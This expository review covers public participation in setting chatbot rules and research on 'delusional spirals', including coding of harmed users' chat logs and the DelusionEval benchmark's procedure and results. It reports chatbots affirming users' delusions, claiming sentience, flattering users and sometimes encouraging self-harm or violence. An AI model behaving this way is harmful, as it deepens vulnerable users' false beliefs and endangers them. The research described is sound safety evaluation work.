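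The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose conversations about stereotypes and left out the most toxic ones. It is therefore unsurprising that participants talked more about bias than about serious harm. Participants also proposed no rules about long-term risks from powerful AI, which Claude's rules cover, but they had little reason to, given the conversations they discussed. They had one chance to change the agenda, when the first group from each community could name missing themes. The researchers added these to the second group's material.

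The discussions were more informative about when a rule matters. Sparrow's rules already banned making assumptions about the user. A participant in the scholarship discussion explained how such an assumption could do harm, since a discouraging answer about money might put someone off higher education altogether.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used voting instead of discussion. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on principles for a "constitution", a list that a model uses during training to choose between possible replies. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything the training method couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. One rejected idea was that the AI should report illegal activity. A constitution can only influence how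 a model replies, but a co-design group could have discussed whether to build a reporting feature.

To select the principles, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B support a statement. If group A is twice as large, about 77 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, which is below the cut-off of about 0.72, so the statement would fail. The researchers had set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

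They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard benchmark, and performed about as well as the other model on language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. The evidence that the model did what the public wanted is weaker, because the researchers didn't directly measure whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow any particular principle.

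### Did any product change?

In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the voting project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported changes to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

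These participants could write their own criteria for judging replies, but they had no say in which prompts they saw, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Their input still changed the rules for a product with a huge number of users, whereas STELA reported no such changes from its more open-ended discussions. This is probably because OpenAI ran the exercise itself and designed it to produce amendments to a document it already used. The Model Spec describes only intended behaviour, so OpenAI would need separate tests to show that its models had changed accordingly.

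More recent projects have given participants more freedom but have had less effect on products. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants felt that chatbots treated problems such as parental pressure or the stigma of mental illness as ordinary individual difficulties. They sketched a chatbot that would begin by asking about things like ethnicity and family life instead of guessing. The workshop produced design principles, which companies don't have to follow.

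In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), high school students spent five 90-minute sessions building a chatbot, testing it for factual errors and revising it after comments from their peers. They controlled almost everything about their own chatbots, though they have no control over the ones they use at home.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes a two-day workshop on human-like AI for teenagers, which brought together academics, child-safety charities, and product and safety teams from industry. Such a group is better placed to change a product than a class of pupils, but its members can only speak on teenagers' behalf. None of these projects dealt with agents that carry out tasks for their users. Co-design might help settle questions about such agents, such as which actions should need approval.

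*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) builds on STELA by having community members help create the data and categories for a test of health chatbots.

### Participation without power

Mona Sloane, Abeba Birhane, Fernando Delgado and their respective colleagues have criticised participation in AI that is brief, unpaid or without real influence. The Australian teams who designed safe spaces that nobody had planned to build are an example from outside AI. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that researchers can end up exploiting communities if they don't pay people or stay in contact with them.

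| Project | What participants gave | Who decided the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot counselling | Up to 18 months of testing and meetings | Counsellors for the prompt, researchers for the list of risks |
| Advisory board on psychological risks | Three hours | Researchers |
| STELA | About two hours | Researchers, after expert review |
| Collective Constitutional AI | At least 30 votes each, plus optional statements | Researchers, who merged and reworded popular statements |
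| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings for 5 to 20 prompts | OpenAI |

The criticism about power is harder for these projects to answer than the one about pay. STELA paid its participants $150 each, and most people in Chandra and colleagues' survey received about $10. The few recruited through social media received nothing, because the ethics board advised against collecting the personal details needed to pay them. STELA shares three authors with Birhane's 2022 paper about power, and it concedes that its own process was not "fully participatory", since participants neither proposed rules directly nor controlled the materials.

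How much this matters depends on what the organisers claim. If people in a three-hour workshop identify a way that chatbots hurt people, the finding is just as useful whoever made the final decisions. But if a company says the public chose its model's rules, the public must have made the final decisions. Paying participants properly and working with the same group for years, as the advisory board's organisers do, makes the work fairer and probably more informative, but it doesn't give participants any authority.

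Giving participants all the authority would also create problems. Bergman and colleagues point out that a community's preferences can conflict with human rights or the law. Participants can overlook risks to themselves. The young adults in Jeon and colleagues' workshop wanted to tell chatbots much more about their backgrounds, but rarely discussed what this would mean for their privacy. A co-design group needs someone who will raise such problems, but participants need to be able to overrule that person on matters of preference.

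### When participants disagree

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule, but the scoring formula is stricter than that, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But the formula protects only the two groups the researchers found in the voting data. If disabled people made up 5 per cent of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily. Selecting for consensus also removes the most divisive statements, so the constitution offers the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most.

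STELA, by contrast, kept a rule even if only one of its researchers had noted it, so its rules could conflict, for example when avoiding harm meant being less helpful. Neither project worked out which rule should take priority, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

Another approach is to stop looking for a single set of rules. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a system called Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to smaller ones that represent particular communities or points of view. This could help where communities want different things, but people within a community also disagree. Jeon and colleagues' participants, a small group of similar age, couldn't agree on what part chatbots should play in formal mental health care. STELA's evidence that its four communities differ is thin, since each comparison rests on only 21 to 30 classified rules.

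Some disagreements may shrink when people discuss exact wording. The psychologists who reviewed the counselling sessions objected to phrases like "I understand" because a model has no experience of its own to draw on, while the advisory board wanted chatbots to respond with "validation, empathy, and compassion". But one of the psychologists also wanted a chatbot to show compassion when referring a suicidal client to a crisis line, and the board thought it might help to remind distressed users that they were talking to a machine. A chatbot could respond to the client who believed her father wished she had never been born by saying that this sounded very painful and asking what had happened to make her think so. This reply would acknowledge her distress without claiming to share it or confirming the belief. Both groups might accept it, but nobody has asked them yet.

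## How can close reading of conversations become a test of models?

Three psychologists could explain why a sympathetic reply was bad for the client who thought she was a burden, but a developer can't ask psychologists to read every reply from every new model. A team based mainly at Stanford University has turned close reading into an automatic test for conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up false beliefs together. The team started with the chat logs of a few people who had come to harm and developed a procedure that can score any language model on parts of those conversations.

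Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026) explains that in a delusional spiral, a chatbot affirms a person's false beliefs and offers comfort and attention without criticism. CBS News reported the case of Micky Small, who was writing stories with ChatGPT and asked how long they had been working on them. ChatGPT said a year and a half, but added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Small already believed in past lives and wanted to know more, and ChatGPT went on to tell her she had lived thousands of them.

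Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion when a person holds on to it despite contrary evidence. Researchers with only a chat log can label what a message says but can't diagnose the person who wrote it.

### Reading and coding 19 people's logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026. People who felt that a chatbot had harmed them could describe what had happened and upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group. According to Michigan Public (2026), its founder, Etienne Brisson, started by searching Reddit for people with similar stories, and its moderators later invited researchers and journalists to meet members who wanted to talk. Journalists also referred some participants after checking the events described in their logs.

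The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't process, or that showed no sign of delusions. This left 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

Five researchers began by reading three complete logs, the only ones they had then. They drafted codes from what they read and from questionnaires that psychiatrists use to assess psychosis. Next they labelled samples of messages by hand, had a language model label the same ones, and rewrote the definitions wherever the labels differed. After three rounds they had reduced 53 draft codes to 28, of which 18 applied to the chatbot's messages and 10 to the user's. One code marks messages in which the chatbot attributes grand or historic significance to the user or their ideas, as when it told someone that their insight could become "multibillion-dollar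 IP". The codebook gave up to 12 examples and counterexamples for each code, with reasons.

The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand, so the researchers gave the codebook to Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The researchers needed many revisions to help the model tell role-play from sincere belief. Three earlier messages give it little context for this, since a user may have set up a story long before.

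To check the labels, the researchers took ten messages that the model had flagged for each code and ten at random, 560 in all. Three of them labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. Their agreement was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. The model's agreement with the human majority was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, nearly as good as could be expected on such a subjective task. But the model did much worse on some codes. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, its kappa was 0.08, hardly better than chance, though the humans' was only 0.45. The human coders were all members of the research team who knew the codebook, and outsiders might agree less.

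Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged under the two most serious codes about users. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 flagged for violence towards others. This removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages that the model had missed, such as ones that used a euphemism.

Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages, and for more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may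 keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to elicit them.

When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed them to help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted them in 9.9 per cent. It also encouraged some users' violent thoughts, though the paper gives the share as 17 per cent in one passage and a third in others.

The researchers had no logs from similar people who came to no harm, so these percentages don't show which behaviours are more common in spirals. Chatbots summarised what the user had just said in 36.3 per cent of their messages, but they may do that just as often with people planning a holiday. Moore and colleagues therefore present the codes as a description of these 19 cases, not as a way to detect others.

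### What happened outside the chat

A log doesn't show whether someone slept, spent their savings or believed what they typed. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Many of those who had given their logs took part in the interviews, and their accounts matched the logs. This is evidence that at least some of the strangest messages were sincere rather than role-play.

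Participants often began with practical tasks, such as writing or organising their work, and only later turned to the chatbot for emotional support or to develop a grand theory. Some came to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Several acted on what it told them by publicising their discoveries, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. People lost sleep, money and the trust of those around them. According to a poster on the same interviews, one person told Yang and colleagues that the chatbot played on a desire for "discovery and visibility and validation". Another had asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

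The interviewees were describing past events, and they came from an online community of people with similar experiences. According to Michigan Public, early members of the Human Line spent much of their time studying transcripts and learning how language models work. The interviewees may therefore have learned to explain their experiences in terms of validation and sycophancy. If so, hearing the same explanation nine times is weaker evidence than it seems.

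Relatives can sometimes notice problems that the user can't. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. People wrote 95 of the reports about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Clinicians working in pairs identified delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The true share is probably higher, because people filling in a short form may not mention the chatbot's replies. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (kappa = 0.52).

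Social isolation appeared in 56.8 per cent of the reports, relationship breakdown in 33 per cent and job loss in 16.8 per cent. Four reports described a death by suicide. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in reports by other people than in first-hand ones, and loss of insight (not recognising that something was wrong) was 38 points more common. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about isolation, which may have prompted some of the answers. Families may also be more likely to report the worst cases. But someone who has lost insight will have difficulty reporting it, so a study that relies only on users' own accounts will tend to miss it.

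None of these reports shows that a chatbot caused the harm. Morrin and colleagues couldn't verify the accounts, and everyone who filled in the form already suspected a chatbot.

### Who kept the delusion going?

The chatbots may have drawn people deeper into their beliefs, or they may have echoed beliefs that would have grown anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to compare these explanations. They had a language model label each message as endorsing a delusion or not. They then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with each turn. In this model, messages from either the user or the chatbot could influence later messages from both.

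When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the statistical model fitted the logs much worse. This is what one would expect if the chatbots were doing more than echoing. The influences also differed in how long they lasted:

| Whose delusional messages influenced whom | Turns until half the influence had gone | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
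| User → chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot → user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User → user | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot → chatbot | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. Over a conversation, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages built up to become the largest. This makes sense because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it works from, and a model that tends to stay consistent will continue in the same way.

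The order of messages is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. If a conversation turned to mysticism for some other reason, both sides might write more delusional messages without either influencing the other. Mehta and colleagues considered an experiment unethical because it would mean trying to make people delusional. A check against human coders also found that about a third of the user messages the language model had marked as delusional were not.

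Still, the result suggests that tests should measure whether a model can recover after giving a harmful reply. Developers usually ask whether a model avoids giving one. Mehta and colleagues argue that they should ask both questions, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give some harmful replies.

### How DelusionEval replays a conversation

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models using real conversation logs. Earlier tests had mostly used invented conversations. One of them, Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, had already shown in 2025 that every model it covered reinforced the delusions of simulated users. But a simulated user behaves as its designer expects, and few designers would have thought of someone who asks their chatbot to choose a name and a face and then wants to travel the world telling people about it.

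The test uses 16 of the codes for chatbot behaviour. Fourteen describe things a chatbot should mostly avoid, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming a unique connection with the user or assisting self-harm. The other two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are things it should do. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and use the existing labels to find stretches where a behaviour was common.
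2. They read the candidates, check that the behaviour is really there, remove identifying details, and keep up to 50 stretches for each code.
3. They give the model under test the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, and it writes the next reply.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores that reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question.
5. They discard the reply and go back to the original conversation, which they now continue up to the user's next message.

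Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the stretch ends. The finished test has 589 different conversation histories from 18 people. Every history that goes past the opening message includes the original chatbot's replies, so a model often has to respond after a string of bad replies, the situation that worried Mehta and colleagues.

The scores become a rate in a simple way:

rate = number of replies that reach the cut-off / number of replies scored

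Suppose the cut-off is 7. One history has five user messages, and the model's replies score 9, 8, 3, 7 and 2. Another has three, and the replies score 1, 7 and 0. Four of the eight replies reach the cut-off, so the rate is 50 per cent. A reply that scores 7 counts as much as one that scores 10, and a 6 doesn't count at all. Long histories also have more influence than short ones, because the formula pools all the replies. Averaging the two histories' separate rates would give 47 per cent.

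### How the models did

These are the rates for three of the 16 codes and some of the models:

| Share of replies (%) | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
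| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than OpenAI's earlier models, but progress had not been steady. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were not reliably safer either. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on any of these three codes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed more delusions than the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AI companies have since released newer models, so the table is more useful for understanding how the test works than for judging the models people use now.

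The codes need separate scores. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion but almost never discouraged self-harm, and an average across the codes could have made it look like one of the safest models in the test.

Letting a model reason for longer before it replied made little difference. A larger Qwen model's reasoning, which the researchers could read, suggests one explanation. The model often justified a reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it noted that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, then answered as a being in love with the user. Treating a conversation as fiction is not a safe default, because one of the original 19 participants started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

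Some codes also pick up ordinary kindness. GPT-5.4 gave "positive affirmation", which the test counts as sycophancy, in 61.7 per cent of the replies tested for it. One reply that received the highest score for this, from the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety. A developer who tried to reduce this rate to zero would produce an unpleasant chatbot. The two protective codes have a similar problem. The formula counts every reply in a history, possibly including replies to messages in which the user has moved on, so the right rate for discouraging self-harm is high but may not be 100 per cent.

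### More conversation, worse replies

Spirals can develop over thousands of messages, so a 20-message history covers only a small part of one. The researchers therefore also gave GPT-5.4 350 more messages from earlier in the conversation. It then failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of replies, compared with 30.0 per cent with the standard histories.

Part of the rise could come from differences between the conversations tested at each length. The researchers could add 350 messages only where the person had already exchanged that many, and conversations that long may be harder cases. The model could also have been copying behaviour repeated in the earlier replies, but the researchers still found an effect of length after controlling for how often that behaviour had occurred. Each additional 100 messages was associated with about four percentage points more delusional content and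 four points less discouragement of harm. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or on assisting harm.

### What a replay leaves out

In DelusionEval, a model's replies never change what happens next. If a model responds to the third message of a conversation history by gently asking the user to show their theory to a physicist, a real user might do so, or get annoyed and leave. But the next message in the test is the one the user sent to the original chatbot months earlier, and the model has to continue from that chatbot's enthusiastic reply. The test can therefore be too harsh on a model that would never have let the conversation get that far. It can also be too lenient, because it doesn't show where a model's own mistakes would have led.

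The researchers also chose the histories because they were harmful, so the rates don't measure how often a model behaves this way in ordinary use. Choosing them this way also means that a rerun is likely to score lower even if the model hasn't changed, just as dice picked out for landing on six will show fewer sixes when rolled again. GPT-4o had written most of the original conversations, yet when the researchers ran it again, the rate for the four delusion-related codes together fell from 86.2 to 50.3 per cent. Some of the fall may also be due to ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of earlier chats, which the test doesn't reproduce. A lower score than the original conversations therefore isn't enough to show that a new model has improved, and it is fairer to compare the new model with the rerun GPT-4o.

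OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was the only judge. On messages that people had labelled by hand, its kappa for the 16 codes was 0.509, somewhat lower than the 0.562 of the Gemini model that had labelled the original logs. The rates are not corrected for the judge's known errors, and each model answered each prompt only once. A gap of three or four points between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the judge's errors can hardly explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok on endorsing delusions. OpenAI helped to fund the work, and its newest model in the test did best. But OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly with the same judge, which is evidence against simple favouritism.

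Finally, all the histories came from just 18 people, who supplied between 3 and 99 each. Six people supplied the histories for romantic interest, and four supplied those for assisting violence. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and the better model stayed ahead in every case, so the results don't depend on any one person. This check can't show how the models would respond to people unlike any of the 18, such as teenagers or people who write in another language.

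### Overreliance without delusion

The diary-keepers who turned to a chatbot every evening had no delusions, so a test for delusions would not detect what worried them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) created a codebook for that kind of problem, the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. They took their codes from published research instead of the logs. They drew 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance from 44 studies, and 35 kinds of harm that can arise in relationships from another 69.

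The lead researchers removed conversations that consisted only of role-play, and five coders then applied the codebook to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. At least one of the overreliance behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, and observable harm in 10.5 per cent.

The taxonomy separates overreliance, which is a way of relying on an AI, from the harm that may result. Someone may seek comfort from a chatbot every day without being harmed, while someone who has hardly used one may be badly upset by a cruel reply. If researchers defined overreliance as reliance that does harm, they could not find out which ways of relying on a chatbot are harmful, because every case of overreliance would be harmful by definition. The coders also had to connect a harm to the AI. Telling Replika about a divorce did not by itself count as harm, even if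 the user was miserable.

The codes do not fully separate behaviours from harms. The list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" on the AI, and the list of harms includes "dependency", which is one of the most frequent harms in the data. This partial overlap makes Nguyen and colleagues' finding that overreliance and harm often occur together less informative.

The figure of 63.2 per cent also sounds worse than it is. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, which could mean asking a character to talk about its "life as a spy". The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Behaviours closer to what most people would call overreliance were rare. In five conversations, users said they didn't need to talk to anyone else, and in one the coders found compulsive return to the chatbot. A few people account for most of what the study found, since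 five conversations contained 61 per cent of the user messages with an overreliance code.

The figure for harm, on the other hand, may be too low, because most of the histories were very short. The median user contributed 47 messages, counting both sides. Among the 63 people whose data included times, the median history covered two sessions and about two and a half hours. In the reports to the Human Line that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. A history of a few hours can't show a friendship fading over a year or a habit forming.

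Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could apply the overreliance codes, and at least one set-up did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. But one message in five in the test sets showed the behaviour, and most of these behaviours are much rarer than that. In a set of 100 real cases and 400 other messages, a detector that finds 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other messages would raise 90 correct alarms and 20 false ones. If only 100 messages in 10,000 were real cases, it would raise the same 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A company that responded to these alarms would mostly be interrupting people whose messages didn't show the behaviour. This is one reason to act on a repeated pattern instead of a single message, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

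The taxonomy can't yet score a model the way DelusionEval does, because its overreliance codes describe what users do, not how the chatbot responds. A developer could adapt it by replaying conversations up to the point where a user says they no longer need their friends, and judging whether the model accepts this or asks about the friends. The donated conversations contain five such messages, so someone would have to collect many more, from people who had been talking to their chatbots for months.

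## How far do findings from a few dozen people generalise?

The conversations in DelusionEval came from 18 people, and 24 people kept diaries for *Generative Confidants*. Whether that is too few depends on what the researchers are trying to show: that something happens, how it happens, or how often it happens.

One case can be enough to show that something happens. If a single Replika user feels guilty about neglecting the app, people can feel guilty towards a chatbot, however unusual that user is. Anyone who disputed this would have to doubt the user's sincerity, and interviewing 500 other people wouldn't resolve that doubt.

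A few cases can also support an explanation of how something happens, because the researcher can trace the steps in each case and compare people who had different outcomes. But estimating how often it happens means drawing conclusions about people the researcher didn't meet. That requires a large sample in which each member of the population had a known chance of being picked, and interview studies rarely have one.

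### The arithmetic of 20 interviews

Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's users have put off seeing a doctor because of something it told them. A researcher interviews 20 users picked at random. The chance that none of them has done this is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of meeting at least one is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation works for experiences that are more or less common:

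| Share of users with the experience | Chance of meeting at least one in 20 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Twenty interviews will therefore reveal most common experiences but few rare ones. If a chatbot has 100 million users, an experience in the bottom row has still happened to 100,000 of them. The table's figures also hold only if everyone who has had an experience mentions it. If only half do, the chance that 20 interviews will turn up an experience shared by 5 per cent of users drops to 40 per cent.

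An experience that nobody mentions in a small study may still be fairly common. If none of the 20 people mentions it, the true rate could still be nearly 14 per cent, because at that rate 5 per cent of random groups of 20 would include nobody who had had it. Even if none of the 24 diary-keepers had felt guilty towards a chatbot, as many as 12 per cent of similar users might.

If 12 of the 20 mention it, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, so a minority of users or more than three-quarters of them might share the experience. This interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and it is valid only if the 20 were chosen at random. Counts from semi-structured interviews are even less reliable, because the researcher follows up different things with different people and may not have asked everyone about the topic.

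Small (2009) calculates in *How many cases do I need?* that a researcher needs 385 randomly chosen people to estimate, within five percentage points, what share of a large population would answer yes to one question.

### Choosing cases by logic

Small, a sociologist, was writing for interviewers and ethnographers who try to make small studies look like surveys. In one of his invented examples, a student wants to know what working-class African Americans think about immigration. She phones 100 people at random and interviews the 35 who agree. That is too few for an estimate, and the sample includes only people willing to talk to a stranger for two hours. Looking for an "average" case doesn't help either. A researcher could interview a 36-year-old woman with average American schooling and earnings for 200 hours about Turkey joining the European Union, and still not know what Americans think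 about it. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) also advises against relying on random selection when there are only a few cases.

Small, adapting Robert Yin's work on case studies, suggests picking each case for what it can add to an explanation. The researcher interviews one person and forms a tentative explanation, then looks for someone similar, to see whether the same thing happened, and for someone who differs in a way that should change the result. The questions become more precise with each interview.

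The bookkeeper may never have rung her friend Jo because Jo was asleep when the bookkeeper was most upset, and by morning the need to talk had passed. To test this explanation, the researcher would next interview someone else who writes to a chatbot late at night, and then someone who does it at lunchtime, when friends would pick up the phone. If lunchtime users don't call their friends either, the time of day can't be the reason, and the explanation has to change.

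Researchers can't conclude that two-thirds of all radiology departments make little use of their AI tools just because two of the three at Urbanside did. A better hypothesis is that radiologists investigate a conflicting result when they have time and other evidence to check it against. This gives a reason and a condition, so other researchers can test it in hospitals that Lebovitz and colleagues never visited. Small, following the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell, thinks case studies should aim for hypotheses of this kind.

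An unusual case can be more useful than a typical one. The software fault in Allegheny was unusual, but it let researchers see whether screeners noticed when a risk score was wrong.

Small overstates the case in arguing that a well-chosen series of interviews can deserve as much confidence as a series of experiments. An experimenter changes one condition and watches what happens, while an interviewer hears people give reasons for their own opinions, and those who give different reasons may differ in many other ways. Choosing cases carefully narrows the possible explanations, but it can't replace an experiment.

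### When to stop interviewing

Jane can't know in advance how many people she will need to interview. Small says she should stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield nothing new. He and his students studied how mothers in New York made friends through their children's daycare centres. After a few dozen interviews they had found six or seven ways, including fundraisers and compulsory meetings, and later interviews added no more.

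Researchers can claim saturation, the point at which further interviews reveal nothing new, more easily than they can demonstrate it. Suppose a chatbot can upset people in 20 ways, and each has happened to 5 per cent of users. Interviews with 20 randomly chosen users would reveal about 13 of these on average and miss seven. Ten more interviews would still have a 60 per cent chance of missing any particular one of the seven, so researchers looking for rare harms can easily stop too soon.

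Researchers can reach saturation quickly by interviewing people who resemble each other, such as members of one support group. Their choice of question matters too. Small acknowledges that in practice Jane, his hypothetical researcher, would narrow her question at some point to avoid interviewing forever. Braun and Clarke see themes as something researchers create, which leads to the more basic objection that there is no fixed stock of themes to run out of.

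A researcher can make the claim more credible by reporting what each of the last ten interviews added and by seeking out people who seem likely to contradict the findings. These steps don't account for people whom nobody thought to look for.

### Would it happen somewhere else?

Even a thorough explanation is drawn from a particular setting. Transferability is the degree to which a finding holds in another setting, and readers judge it by comparing the two. The original researchers can help by describing their setting in detail, including how busy people were, what the system showed them and who took the blame for mistakes.

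Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft its discharge notes and looks to Urbanside for lessons. The breast specialists there were rushed and mostly ignored their tool. That finding seems likely to transfer, because equally rushed doctors will probably skim the drafts. The lung specialists' careful checking is less certain to transfer, because they had formed their own view before they saw the tool's output.

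Sensible readers could disagree about which differences matter. A study in the second hospital would settle the question there, and a small one might be enough because the researchers would already know what to look for.

### What people say and what they do

A bigger sample doesn't help if people describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do in a real situation from what they say about it.

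People don't always do what they say they would. In the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, who were refused service once in 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Six months later he asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a more recent study, employers' survey answers implied that they would call back 61.7 per cent of Black applicants with a criminal record, but when such applicants applied, employers called back 14.7 per cent. LaPiere's proprietors behaved better than they said they would and the employers behaved worse, so researchers can't correct for the gap by adjusting everyone's answers in the same direction.

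People can misreport their behaviour without lying. Jerolmack and Khan describe factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had observed them thought they were answering as if asked how often they ought to go. Someone who tells an interviewer that they always check a chatbot's facts may be doing the same.

Jerolmack and Khan want more ethnography because it records behaviour directly. They accept that interviews are useful for learning about feelings, past events and things a researcher can't watch. They also accept that what people say is sometimes a very good predictor of what they do, as with voting.

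Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that the question of whether attitudes predict behaviour is too narrow. Interviews can show how people classify the world and what they hope for. It is also easier to plan a comparison between two groups of interviewees than between two neighbourhoods. Watching people doesn't reveal why they act as they do. According to Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, others replied that talk is a kind of action.

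That last reply applies especially well to chatbots, since much of what people do with a chatbot is talk to it, and the log records every word. Which source to trust depends on the claim. The diary-keeper who felt "unseen" is the best witness to that feeling, but people can be wrong about their own decisions. The Allegheny screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, yet researchers watched it change one.

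### Sixty-five per cent of people, 47 per cent of tasks

Anthropic (2025) published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. The study distinguished augmentation, in which the person and the AI work on a task together, from automation, in which the AI does the task itself. Sixty-five per cent of interviewees described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 per cent as automation. But when Anthropic classified conversations with Claude, 47 per cent of tasks involved augmentation and 49 per cent automation.

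Anthropic says people may exaggerate how much they contribute, but it also gives other possible explanations. The interviewees came from platforms that pay people for small online jobs, and they may differ from Claude's users. They may also use other companies' chatbots for other kinds of work. And a conversation can look like automation even if the person later rewrites the result in another program.

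The two figures also count different things, which alone could produce the gap. Suppose 100 people each bring ten tasks to an AI. Sixty-five of them work with it on six tasks and hand over four, while the other 35 work with it on two and hand over eight. If asked about AI's main role, 65 of the 100 people would accurately say augmentation, but only 460 of the 1,000 tasks, or 46 per cent, would be augmentation.

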